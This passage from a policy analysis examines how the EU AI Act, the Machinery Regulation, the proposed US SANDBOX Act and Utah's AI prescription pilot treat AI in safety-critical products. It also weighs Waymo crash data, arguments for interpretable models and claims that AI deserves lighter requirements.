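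| Utah's regulatory mitigation agreements | AI technology | Relax state rules for one company at a time | Terms negotiated with the state |

### What the EU counts as AI

The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" that can influence its surroundings. The system may keep learning after deployment but does not have to. The word "infers" separates AI from ordinary software, so many disputes about the definition will probably be about what that word means.

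The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) interpret inference as covering programs that learn from data and programs that reason from knowledge people have encoded, such as early expert systems for medical diagnosis. They exclude programs that only carry out rules written by people, classical rules of thumb, and simple predictions, such as forecasting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average. Under these guidelines, a chess program that looks ahead and scores each position by a hand-written formula is not AI.

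It is unclear which of the collision-avoidance products meet the definition. TCAS II would probably fall outside it because engineers wrote its rules. The neural network's maker could reasonably argue that the network is not AI, even though it learned from data and looks like an obvious case. The Commission also excludes machine-learning models that "approximate functions or parameters in optimization problems while maintaining performance", and this network exists to approximate a table of optimal advisories. ACAS Xa is also hard to classify, because the guidelines list optimisation methods among AI techniques but exclude tools that improve well-established optimisation methods.

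The guidelines are also unclear about whether medical expert systems count as AI. One passage gives early medical expert systems as an example of AI, while another mentions "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining how to tell them apart. The Commission treats many years of established use as a sign that a system does only basic data processing, although a product's age doesn't affect how badly it could hurt someone.

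The guidelines do not bind the courts. The Commission wants authorities to judge each system by its architecture and function, so a maker cannot avoid the Act just by removing the term "AI" from its marketing, but it can still describe the system's function in a way that fits one of the exclusions.

### When the AI Act adds requirements

Most AI systems face no requirements under the Act. Under Article 6(1), AI is high-risk if it is a product covered by certain EU product laws, or a safety component of one, and those laws require a third-party conformity assessment. In this assessment, an independent body checks that the product meets the legal requirements. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026) describe the aim as covering only AI that affects the safety of products the EU already regulates.

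The maker of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check the quality of its training data, document the system, and make it robust and secure. People must be able to oversee the system, which is a control requirement, and users must be able to interpret its output, which is an understanding requirement. These requirements add to existing product law. A lift maker that uses AI to detect people in the doorway must satisfy the rules for both lifts and AI, and meeting one set does not reduce what the other requires, except where the two overlap.

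Under the Act, the AI label is only a first filter, and a system's classification then depends on what it does. However, the severity of potential harm affects classification mostly through older decisions about which products need an outside assessor. If legislators had already let makers assess a product themselves, a dangerous AI component in it may fall outside the high-risk category.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

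*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act before most of the high-risk rules took effect. It came into force on 27 July 2026. The requirements for AI in regulated products will now apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The date for a separate list of high-risk uses, including biometric identification, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The stated reasons for the postponement were late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated on 21 October 2026, also gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect.

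The delay does not exempt AI from existing product law. A medical device that contains a neural network must still pass the usual assessment for medical devices in 2027. The EU has postponed an increase in requirements but has not lowered them below those for conventional products.

Makers of medical devices and lifts will have to meet the requirements for high-risk AI directly. Makers of aircraft and cars will meet them only as far as EU bodies write them into each industry's own rules, as EASA is doing for aviation. The Omnibus also moved machinery from the first group to the second. The Commission must now add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, with a level of protection consistent with the AI Act, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. According to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* by EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with occupational risks, the practical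 benefit is that a manufacturer should not need separate assessments for an AI safety component and the whole machine.

The Commission can exempt products that remain in the direct group from particular AI Act requirements where product law already provides equal or better protection. If the Commission judges equivalence correctly, this changes how the products comply without reducing protection.

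A revised definition of "safety component" could matter more. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI used solely for convenience, efficiency or other purposes unrelated to safety does not qualify. In a lift, a program that decides which car to send to which floor would usually not qualify, because its failure only makes people wait.

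The maker decides what a component is for, so the part of the definition about failure is an important protection against descriptions chosen to avoid the rules. If the dispatching program could also open the doors between floors, its failure would endanger passengers, and the rules would apply even if the maker called it an efficiency feature. A similar check would have helped with MCAS. The maker still makes the initial judgment, so an authority has to be willing to challenge it.

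The new rules also exempt many older products. If a maker has lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk system before the rules apply, it can keep selling identical units without meeting the rules until it significantly changes the design. A company that sells a single unit of a new AI-controlled medical device in July 2028 could therefore sell thousands more in 2030. This spares makers from certifying old designs again, but it gives them a reason to put off improvements. A maker that wants to retrain a network to correct a weakness may have to weigh the benefit against the cost of complying with the Act.

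In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) says the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and calls the Omnibus "more cosmetic than real". Raposo is right that the amendments mainly buy time, since they leave most of the requirements in place. But the transfer of machinery and the narrower definition of a safety component are real changes that may determine whether some products face the requirements at all.

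### Machines that learn

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), uses a more specific criterion than "AI" for requiring outside assessment. It applies from 20 January 2027, according to IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. Manufacturers can assess most machinery themselves, but six categories always need an outside assessor. According to the European Parliament's summary, these include vehicle servicing lifts and portable cartridge-fired tools. Two of the six cover safety functions with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", one for components sold separately and one for systems built into a machine.

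Some factory robots must stop when a person comes near. If such a robot uses a fixed light beam and a hand-written rule, the machine-learning categories do not apply. If it uses a camera and a program that learns to recognise people, the manufacturer needs an outside assessor. A learning program that only chooses the quickest way to stack boxes does not trigger this requirement, because it does not perform a safety function.

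The drafters gave their reasons in the introductory part of the regulation (Council of the European Union, 2023). The previous law listed machinery for special treatment because its use was dangerous or because it had a critical protective function. The drafters of the new law recognised that some ways of building a machine may add risk whatever its use. Self-evolving systems depend on data, can be opaque, and may be autonomous and connected to other equipment. The drafters concluded that these features could considerably increase the probability and severity of harm. They excluded software that cannot learn or evolve and only carries out programmed functions.

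The extra requirement need not be permanent. The Commission can put a category of machinery on the strict list if it presents a serious risk and there are no suitable standards, or if existing methods for assessing the risk of a new technology are uncertain. It can move a category to a second list, which lets manufacturers assess their own products if they follow harmonised standards. The Commission could therefore relax the procedure on the basis of better evidence if engineers develop reliable standards for learned safety components.

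The term "self-evolving" plainly covers a program that keeps learning in the factory, but it may not cover one that the manufacturer trains and then freezes. Intertek (2025), a company that tests and certifies products, argues that frozen models also qualify because their behaviour evolved during training. Intertek would gain business from that reading, but it has a fair point, since a frozen network can be as opaque and as dependent on its data as one that keeps learning. But a frozen network does not change after assessment, so a manufacturer could argue that it can no longer evolve. The FAA avoids this ambiguity by using separate terms for learned and learning AI.

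Moving machinery out of the AI Act's direct scope also creates a timing gap. From January 2027, an outside assessor has to examine self-evolving safety components, but the detailed AI requirements for machinery may not arrive until August 2028. For up to 18 months, assessors may have to work from the regulation's general safety requirements.

### Waivers in the United States

In September 2025, Senator Ted Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act, named after regulatory sandboxes, which let companies try products under relaxed rules and official supervision. Hendrix and Lennett (2025), in *US Senator Ted Cruz Proposes SANDBOX Act to Waive Federal Regulations*, report that the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy would run the programme. AI developers could ask the office for waivers or modifications of federal regulations to test products or offer them temporarily.

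Applicants for a waiver would have to explain their project's benefits, its foreseeable risks and how they would reduce those risks. Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Unveils SANDBOX Act to Ease Federal AI Rules* adds that participants would have to tell the public they were in the programme and report any harm within 72 hours. A waiver would last up to two years, and a company could renew it for up to ten years in total.

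Cruz said in Roll Call's *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework* (2025) that a sandbox "is not a free pass". The reporting duty supports that description, but eligibility still depends on using AI. The bill would not help a company with an unusual mechanical brake or a conventional program, even if it had an equally good reason to want a trial.

As of May 2026, the last action on the bill recorded in Legisletter's *S. 2750* was its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on 10 September 2025. The bill will lapse if it has not passed by the time the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

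Utah already grants relief of this kind through regulatory mitigation agreements, which its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy negotiates with companies that use AI. According to the National Law Review, these agreements can cover compensation for users, time to correct violations, and civil fines. In January 2026, the office approved an agreement with Doctronic, a health technology company whose software renews prescriptions without a clinician deciding each case.

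The relief has limits. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic Final Agreement* (2026) lasts 12 months. The software can only renew existing prescriptions from a licensed professional, for 30, 60 or 90 days at a time. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, written seven months into the partnership, reports that Doctronic restricted the service to 191 common drugs, including psychiatric medicines and birth control.

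Utah can relax only its own rules, so a state agreement cannot determine whether software is a medical device under federal law. Software that renews prescriptions by itself does not support a clinician's decision, so it would probably fail the FDA's test for exempt medical software.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* describes the aim as faster prescription renewals with the "same safety and quality standards patients expect". The state thus claims to have changed how the standards are met without lowering them. But a clinician who renews a prescription may notice that a patient has lost weight or started another drug. That chance is part of the protection patients normally get, so the state has to show that something else replaces it.

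### Does the Utah trial produce good evidence?

One argument for the trial is that delays can also harm patients, such as those who run out of blood pressure tablets. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that failure to take medicines as prescribed causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States. That figure covers every reason for missing medicines, so it does not measure how many deaths faster renewals would prevent. A renewal is also usually a simpler decision than a new prescription, and the state could not find out whether automated renewal was safe if it never let anyone try it.

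Doctors' organisations are concerned about what patients may lose. In a letter on 20 April 2026, Utah's Medical Licensing Board strongly recommended suspending the pilot (Hooper Lundy, *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*). Eleven of its 14 members signed the letter, according to the state's reply the next day (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued oversight by physicians. Doctors have a professional interest in keeping this work, but they also see patients whose routine renewals turn out to be mistakes.

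The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether the pilot should require access to the health records kept by a patient's usual provider. It compares the advantages of such access with the information that prescribers across the country routinely have when they renew a drug. This comparison is sensible because a clinician may also lack the full record, but missing information can still be harmful. If a patient forgets to mention kidney disease, a program that relies on the patient's answers may renew a drug that the record would have ruled out.

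Doctronic's main published figure is that its system matches physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time, according to a company statement that Deseret News (2026) reported when the pilot began. If that rate applied to renewals, the software would disagree with a physician in 100 of every 10,000 cases. Some of those disagreements would be harmless, and in others the software might be right. A regulator needs to know how many would injure someone, which an agreement rate does not measure.

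If Utah wanted 95% confidence that fewer than one renewal in 10,000 leads to serious harm, it would need about 30,000 representative renewals without such a case, and it would have to follow up with the patients to confirm this. It would also need a comparison with renewals by clinicians, who make mistakes too. Twelve months may be enough to collect the renewals but may be too short to reveal harm that develops slowly, for example from a drug that requires regular blood tests.

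### Trials and lasting exemptions

A supervised trial can justify a temporary departure from ordinary rules because it limits the number of people at risk and produces evidence for the next decision. The Utah Department of Commerce justifies a second 12-month agreement on prescription renewals by saying that the state wants data before it changes the law permanently. It adds that such an agreement is not an endorsement of the technology.

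The FDA's exemption for software that clinicians can check, by contrast, has no end date, and makers do not have to report malfunctions to the agency. A lasting exemption can be reasonable when the risk is low and well understood. It saves small companies the cost of repeated applications and lets them plan beyond the next renewal date. But if the original judgment about the risk was wrong, the authority may not learn of it.

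The SANDBOX Act would fall between the two. A two-year waiver with prompt reporting of harm looks like a trial, but four renewals would extend it to ten years, longer than many software products stay on the market. A regulator could keep the waiver closer to a trial by setting in advance how many people may use the product, what result would end the waiver early, and what evidence would justify a renewal. Otherwise the company could keep its waiver just because nothing had visibly gone wrong.

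The EU's sandboxes let companies develop and test AI for a limited time before putting it on the market, under a plan agreed with the authorities. The Omnibus requires each member state to have access to at least one by 2 August 2027. The tests may take place in real conditions, so they can still expose people to risk. But at the end a high-risk product has to meet the AI Act's requirements, whereas an American waiver would let a company offer a product without having to meet the usual requirements.

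### Gaining by dropping the label, and by adopting it

A hypothetical infusion pump gives patients an anaesthetic. An established but slow mathematical model estimates how much of the drug is in the patient's blood, and a standard formula turns the estimate into a flow rate. The maker trains a small neural network to imitate the slow model and advertises the pump as having "AI dosing". A failure of the network could kill a patient, and the pump needs third-party assessment, so the network would be a high-risk AI system from August 2028.

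The maker then stops calling it AI and describes it as a faster way to run an established model. The European Commission's guidelines give this description some support, because they don't count machine learning as AI when it speeds up traditional physics-based simulations or estimates values for established physics models. An authority might reply that the Commission didn't have models of a drug's movement through the body in mind, or that the network in effect decides the dose. If the maker won, the AI Act's requirements would no longer apply, even though the pump and the network's weights had not changed.

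The pump would still be examined under medical device law, but its maker would no longer have a specific duty to check the training data. If those data included few very heavy patients, the network might underestimate the amount of drug in their blood, and the pump would then give them too much. A good medical device assessor might find the problem anyway, but whether the law explicitly required the maker to look for it would depend on the label.

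In Utah, a company could instead gain by calling its system AI. Suppose a rival to Doctronic renewed prescriptions for blood pressure tablets using 12 fixed questions. If every answer fell within a range set by doctors, the program would approve the renewal. Otherwise, it would refer the patient to a clinic. Anyone could read the rules and test every combination of answers. The company would need relief from the same state rules as Doctronic, but the office could not offer it an agreement if it did not regard a questionnaire as AI technology.

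If the company added a language model to reword the questions and interpret the replies, it could apply, even though the program would be harder to check and could misread "I stopped taking it" as "I am taking it". Even without the language model, calling the questionnaire an "AI expert system" might be enough, because many legal definitions of AI are broad enough to cover a set of written rules, as Weitzel found. The office could refuse the application, but the law would have given the company a reason to use the label or a less predictable technology.

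### Should safety law mention AI at all?

Some lawyers and engineers prefer technology-neutral law, which sets the same requirements however a product works. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, for example, covers software whether or not it is AI, so the pump's maker would face the same liability for a defect under either description. Liability cannot replace approval, because it compensates people after they have been hurt, but the directive shows that legislators can cover software without defining AI.

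Neutral rules also avoid pushing makers towards worse technology. The Commission's guidelines exclude logistic regression, a simple statistical method, from the definition of AI. The pump's maker might choose logistic regression over the neural network to avoid the AI Act, even if it made five dangerous errors in 100,000 doses and the network made one.

Supporters of AI-specific law answer that a neutrally worded rule can still assume an older technology. For example, a neural network can meet a requirement for full test coverage with a single picture, which does not show that it works. The Omnibus similarly defends the AI Act as complementing existing product law by addressing risks such as bias, unpredictable behaviour and poor robustness. Conventional programs can also be unpredictable or easy to attack, but few older rules required makers to check whether their training examples resembled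 the people who would use the product.

A rule can set requirements according to a system's specific properties instead of the AI label. Under the AI Act as amended, the requirements for training data apply only to high-risk systems that makers develop by training. For other high-risk AI, such as an expert system with written rules, the data requirements cover only the data used for testing. This distinction is relevant because whether a system was trained affects the evidence for its safety. Legislators tried to do the same with self-evolving behaviour in the Machinery Regulation, and the argument over frozen networks shows that they have to define such properties carefully. An inspector can at least find out whether a program learned from data and whether it still changes in service. Finding out whether a model goes beyond "basic data processing" is much harder.

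Utah could combine the two approaches by opening its trials to any automated prescription renewal and setting the same limit on harm for every company, so that no company would gain by changing what it called its product. The maker of the questionnaire would have to show that its rules were medically sound and that the program followed them. Doctronic would also have to show how its software handles vague or mistaken replies, and retest it after each change to the model.

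## Are there good reasons to ask less of AI?

The SANDBOX Act and Utah's prescription trial both offer AI companies relief from ordinary rules. Supporters of such relief argue that AI already does less harm than what it replaces, that society trusts people and medicines it cannot explain, that nobody could meet the usual requirements, or that rivals will not wait. Such an argument might justify a lower safety level (the regulator tolerates more harm), a lower understanding requirement (the maker has less to explain), or neither.

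### When the alternative is a human driver

Robotaxis provide the best evidence that a system with learned components can do less harm than people. By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million driverless miles in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes with the number it would expect from human drivers over the same distance.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
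|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | About 1,023 | About 182 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | About 58 | About 3 | 95% fewer |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% fewer |
| Injury when vehicles collide at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% fewer |
| Injury when one vehicle runs into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% fewer |

If these figures are right, a city that keeps robotaxis out for another year accepts injuries it could have prevented. Waymo cites a RAND model in which deploying cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. Suppose human drivers injure 1,000 people a year on a city's taxi trips, and a robotaxi system would prevent 20% of those injuries now and 90% starting five years from now. Over ten years, the city would prevent 5,500 injuries by admitting the system now, compared with 4,500 by waiting five years.

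The comparison group is everyone who drives a passenger vehicle on the same kinds of road in the same counties, including drunk drivers and people in old cars. Waymo took the human crashes from police records, adjusted for the 32% of injury crashes that go unreported, and gave more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. The age of the cars seems to matter little, because a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles found 90% fewer injury claims for Waymo than for cars built between 2018 and 2021.

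An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) reached a similar conclusion. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes how IIHS researchers reviewed crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and kept the crashes that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% lower than human drivers', and 81% fewer injury crashes. The result depends on the researchers' judgment of what people would report, but if they had counted twice as many Waymo crashes, the rate would still have been more than a third lower.

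The institute's main criticism is that only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, which it does voluntarily, so nobody can calculate how often other companies' cars crash. The argument from better outcomes can therefore be made for Waymo, but not for robotaxis in general, and still less for AI in general.

### Deaths, and roads the figures leave out

It is not yet possible to tell whether Waymo's cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. The company does not report deaths separately because it has driven too few miles for a meaningful comparison. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause about three deaths over the same distance. Waymo has had about three crashes in the serious category, which includes any fatal crashes for which the company has obtained a police report. Neither zero nor three deaths over that distance would show with 95% confidence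 that the cars beat the national rate. The large fall in serious injuries is a good reason to expect fewer deaths, but a rare kind of failure could kill people without causing many lesser injuries first.

Waymo's figures also leave out freeways, where its problems in 2026 were most obvious. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, describes 13 cases in which its cars entered freeway construction zones. In six, all in Phoenix in April, cars drove past ramp closure signs. In the other seven, all in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May, cars drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. The software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo stopped driverless freeway trips, began returning to freeways on 25 June, and had updated every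 car by 29 June.

The repair was not enough. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that three cars entered a closed section of Route 101 on 5 November, and that the next day another tried to pass police cars that were slowing traffic. On 11 November, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo then suspended driverless freeway trips nationwide. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo later recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles.

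Waymo reported no injuries or collisions in these incidents, so they would not appear in an injury count even if it covered freeways. But a car driving at speed through a construction zone could kill workers there. A regulator relying on the 82% figure would have had no warning of this danger.

Other repairs are also in doubt. In December 2025, Waymo recalled software that let cars stop for a school bus and then move off while its lights were still flashing. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that the regulator began examining the repair in November 2026, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after the date Waymo gave for installing the new software. According to NHTSA, Waymo also recalled cars in May 2026 that might slow down for a flooded road and then drive into the water. A record from ordinary streets on ordinary days covers such conditions poorly.

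The software also changes. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua (*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, 2026) that this makes it hard to draw firm conclusions from miles driven by earlier versions. Waymo replies that researchers commonly pool different versions of a safety technology, and that most of its miles are recent. Pooling is a fair way to find out whether robotaxis have reduced injuries so far, but it is a weaker basis for approving a new update.

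### How much less certainty is reasonable?

A regulator might still approve a system before it is sure of the benefits. Suppose it is 90% sure that robotaxis would halve the 1,000 injuries a year, but thinks there is a 10% chance that they would double them. The expected number of injuries is 0.9 × 500 + 0.1 × 2,000, or 650. If the regulator cares only about the expected total, it should approve the robotaxis, because insisting on 99% certainty would lead to more injuries on average.

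This argument works because human driving is so dangerous. In aviation, the same reasoning usually leads to the opposite conclusion. Suppose an existing landing system causes one catastrophe per billion hours, and a new one will probably cause none but has a 1% chance of causing one per million hours. The new system's expected rate is ten per billion hours, ten times that of the old one, even though the new system is probably safer.

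The argument from better outcomes can therefore justify accepting more uncertainty where the existing harm is large, especially if the authority starts with a few vehicles and can stop the trial. It does not justify accepting more harm than people already suffer, and it applies equally to technology that isn't AI, such as a new kind of brake. It also gives little reason to relax the requirement to understand the system, since Waymo's engineers have to know why the cars enter closed lanes before they can be confident that a repair will work.

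Waymo writes that before releasing a new version, it decides whether the version is safe enough through a safety case, a structured argument with evidence. It then uses crash figures to check that process. Waymo does not ask regulators to treat its crash record as sufficient, and it writes that the comparison with human drivers is not meant to establish what level of safety is reasonable.

### People and drugs that nobody can explain

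London (2019) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* that medicine has always relied on treatments that work for unknown reasons. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain, and they still do not fully know how lithium steadies mood. London concludes that where knowledge of causes is incomplete, being able to explain a result can matter less than being able to produce it and check that it is accurate.

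Relying on a plausible mechanism without a trial can also lead a regulator to approve a treatment that increases deaths. Cardiologists once gave certain drugs to heart attack survivors to suppress irregular heartbeats, which often precede sudden death. The drugs did suppress them, but in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, around 1990, more patients died on the drugs than on a placebo.

But the comparison with drugs supports heavy testing. A new drug normally must go through controlled trials on people, and its molecule does not change afterwards. Most AI medical devices in the United States reach the market through a route that does not require prospective testing on people, and their makers may update them. A company that cites aspirin to avoid explaining its software should expect to supply the same kind of evidence as a drug company.

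Drug trials cannot support the strictest requirements either. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none dies from it, the testing formula gives 95% confidence only that the drug kills fewer than one patient in 1,000. Doctors may accept that for a serious illness, but the same evidence would be far too weak for a pilotless landing. The analogy with drugs therefore applies to the defibrillator but not to the airliner.

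In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) review evidence that people have limited insight into their own decisions, and they doubt that human decision-making is as transparent as critics of AI assume. When people ask someone to justify a decision, they expect an answer in terms of beliefs and goals. A pilot who abandons a landing can say that there was a truck on the runway, and nobody expects her to describe what happened in her brain. Zerilli and colleagues conclude that algorithms should offer the same kind of justification, and that regulators who demand an account of a system's internal structure may be asking for more than is useful.

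Günther and Kasirzadeh (2022) reply in *Algorithmic and human decision making* that a double standard is sometimes right. They describe situations in which algorithms should be more transparent than people and apply the argument to automated transport.

A driving test illustrates why people and machines may need different evidence. If a learner drives for 40 minutes without a serious mistake, the formula supports only the claim that such mistakes happen less than once every 13 minutes or so. That would not be enough to license a machine, but an examiner can license the learner because people are alike in ways that examiners know well. Someone who brakes for a pedestrian in a red coat will brake for one in a blue coat, and someone who understands one road closure will probably understand the next. A network may lack those abilities even if it passes the same test. Human drivers are also less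 likely to make the same mistake at the same time, whereas seven Waymo cars drove into a closed lane on a single day.

People also face scrutiny. An airline pilot needs hundreds of hours of training, medical examinations and repeated simulator checks, and usually flies with a second pilot. The evidence authorities require differs between people and machines, much as it does between hand-written code and trained components.

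The double-standards argument succeeds against some understanding requirements. If tests on a representative sample can show that a function meets its required failure rate, a regulator gains little by also requiring an explanation of how the system works. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 strengthen the argument against requiring explanations for users, since doctors and patients often followed wrong advice when it came with a convincing explanation. None of this supports a lower safety level, because London's argument depends on checking that the results are good.

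### When a readable model works as well

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2019) disputes the assumption behind the arguments so far that a maker has to choose between accuracy and understanding. A person can follow how an interpretable model gets from input to output. Rudin argues that when the data consist of meaningful quantities, such as age or blood pressure, interpretable models often predict about as well as opaque ones.

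One of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. Rudin describes a rule that does about as well on data from Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, or has more than three previous offences. Anyone can see what this rule takes into account and argue about whether it is fair.

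Rudin also objects to explaining an opaque model with a second, simpler model that imitates it. If the simpler model always matched the original, it could replace it. If it matches only 90% of the time, its explanation is wrong in one case in ten, and the user does not know which cases those are.

Reading a model can also reveal faults that accuracy tests miss. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a readable model that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. The model had learned that asthma lowers the risk. Asthma patients did die less often in the hospital records, because doctors had treated them as urgent cases and given them intensive care. A hospital that used the prediction to send such patients home could have killed them. More testing on the same records would have supported the false rule, since the records contained the same pattern.

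The case for readable models is weaker when the input is an image or a sound. A pixel means nothing by itself, and engineers have not written rules for recognising a pedestrian that match a trained network. Rudin points to networks that justify a classification by showing which parts of the picture resemble parts of known examples. This is more informative than an answer alone, but learned weights still determine what counts as a resemblance, so a reviewer cannot trace the whole decision.

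Engineers want the collision-avoidance networks mainly to save memory, so a regulator could reasonably ask whether a computer with enough memory for the original table would cost less than the assurance a network needs.

Rudin's argument therefore supports a stricter understanding requirement in some cases. A regulator could require a maker who wants to use an opaque model for a dangerous task to show that it tried a readable one and measured the difference. Suppose the readable model misses 50 of 1,000 dangerous infections and the opaque model misses 48. That difference is too small to justify losing a reviewer's ability to find something like the asthma error. If the opaque model missed only 20, a hospital would have a good reason to want it, and the regulator could ask for other evidence, such as a trial.

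### A requirement that nobody can meet

Some developers object that a requirement no trained component can satisfy amounts to a ban. If an authority requires them to state the purpose of every weight in a network, it has rejected the network before seeing any evidence about it, and the public loses any benefits it would have brought. Authorities approve ordinary software for airliners without proof that it meets the one-in-a-billion target, so developers of networks can fairly ask why only they should have to supply such proof.

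Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a leading AI textbook, rejects this excuse. At a public question session in January 2026, he described technology companies as saying that governments may not impose any requirement on risk because the companies do not know how to comply with one. He answered, "That argument wouldn't go down too well for nuclear power stations", and also named medicines, buildings and aeroplanes (Stellar Moments, *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech*, 2026).

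Russell illustrated the point by imagining an aviation industry that breeds giant birds to carry passengers. The birds keep eating people or dropping them in the ocean. When the FAA asks for evidence of safety, the companies reply that they can't guarantee it because they don't know how the birds work. Russell suggested that training an enormous opaque model may be an unsuitable way to build something that needs strong guarantees. If so, the product itself is the reason its maker can't comply, and the regulator has no duty to relax its requirements.

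The analogy is persuasive about the birds, but people have long travelled on animals they did not understand. Riders learned by experience what a horse could do, trained it, and controlled it with a bridle. Guide dogs lead blind people through traffic after long training and testing. The bird is unacceptable because it carries hundreds of passengers, has killed many of them, and leaves nobody able to intervene. Russell was mostly talking about very powerful general-purpose models, for which he would tolerate perhaps a one in 100 million chance per year of human extinction. His argument is much weaker against a small network that recommends a cruising altitude.

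How an authority should treat a requirement that AI developers cannot meet depends on whether anyone else can meet it. If nobody can with any technology, as with demonstrating a software failure rate of one in a billion hours, the authority should admit this and state what it accepts instead, for both AI and ordinary software. If only developers of neural networks cannot meet it, the authority should find out what the requirement protects. For example, tracing every line of code to a requirement helps find unwanted behaviour. If a developer has another way to find such behaviour, the authority should consider that method, but without one the danger remains.

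Regulators can refuse a network one role and still allow it in others. EASA's initial limit on trained components leaves them many uses on an aircraft. When British nuclear inspectors could not fully verify software, they capped how much safety it could provide. The impossibility argument can support different means of compliance but not a lower safety level, because a passenger is in no less danger when engineers cannot measure that danger.

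### Rivals will not wait

Armed forces, unlike taxi companies, may face enemies who use AI against them, which gives them a further reason to deploy it quickly. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which the US Congress set up, warned in its *Final Report* (2021) that human operators would be unable to defend against AI-enabled drone swarms, missiles or cyberattacks without AI of their own. On this view, delay leads to deaths, just as it does with robotaxis. If an enemy sends 100 drones a day and a new defence would stop 90 of them instead of 50, each day of further testing lets 40 more through.

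A commander in that position could reasonably accept a risk of hitting friendly aircraft that would be intolerable at a civilian airport. But this reason doesn't depend on how the defence works, and it would equally justify using a better conventional gun early. The US military's safety standard already lets a senior enough official accept a high risk after a formal assessment. Urgency can therefore justify a lower safety level for a particular weapon for as long as the emergency lasts.

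Official policy has treated speed and assurance as compatible. The commission devoted a chapter of its report to establishing justified confidence in AI systems. The Defense Department's 2023 directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* called for rigorous verification and realistic testing. It defined an autonomous weapon by its ability to select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether or not it used AI. Some politicians have been less patient. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) quotes US Vice President JD Vance as saying that the future of AI "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety".

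Khlaaf and Myers West, of the AI Now Institute, argue that this attitude harms the side that adopts it. A model that fails unpredictably can cause tactical and strategic mistakes. If a military system shares components with a commercial one, an enemy who tampers with the commercial model's training data may be able to compromise the military system too. Some deployed systems may therefore help the enemy, so the number deployed is a poor measure of military strength. This is a good reply to anyone who considers only the harm from delay, but it does not settle cases where the enemy is already attacking and the existing defence is failing.

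They also argue that AI developers have kept the vocabulary of safety engineering while changing its meaning. Engineers normally begin with a tolerable level of risk, then use a safety case to argue that a particular system meets it in a particular use. For example, an industrial shutdown system at safety integrity level 2 must fail in no more than one demand in 100, and its maker has to provide evidence that it does. Khlaaf and Myers West point out that Google DeepMind's safety framework instead describes a target "set based on a safety case", which reverses the order. They also criticise claims that a model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe", because such claims don't give a probability, specify a use or define catastrophe.

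The criticism is sound, but how much it matters depends on how people use these documents. A company can reasonably check a general-purpose model for dangerous abilities before anyone has chosen a use for it, and no established threshold exists for those checks. But it is dangerous for a military buyer to treat the result as evidence about a specific system, because a model that refuses to help with bioweapons may still mistake an ambulance for a missile launcher.

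### Starr's thresholds

Khlaaf and Myers West base much of their case on Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on commercial nuclear power. Starr helped found the formal analysis of technological risk. He distinguished the amount of risk a society will bear from the threshold above which someone must act to reduce it. Technical experts could calculate how likely an accident was and how many people it would kill, but in a democracy the public and its representatives had to decide what risk was acceptable.

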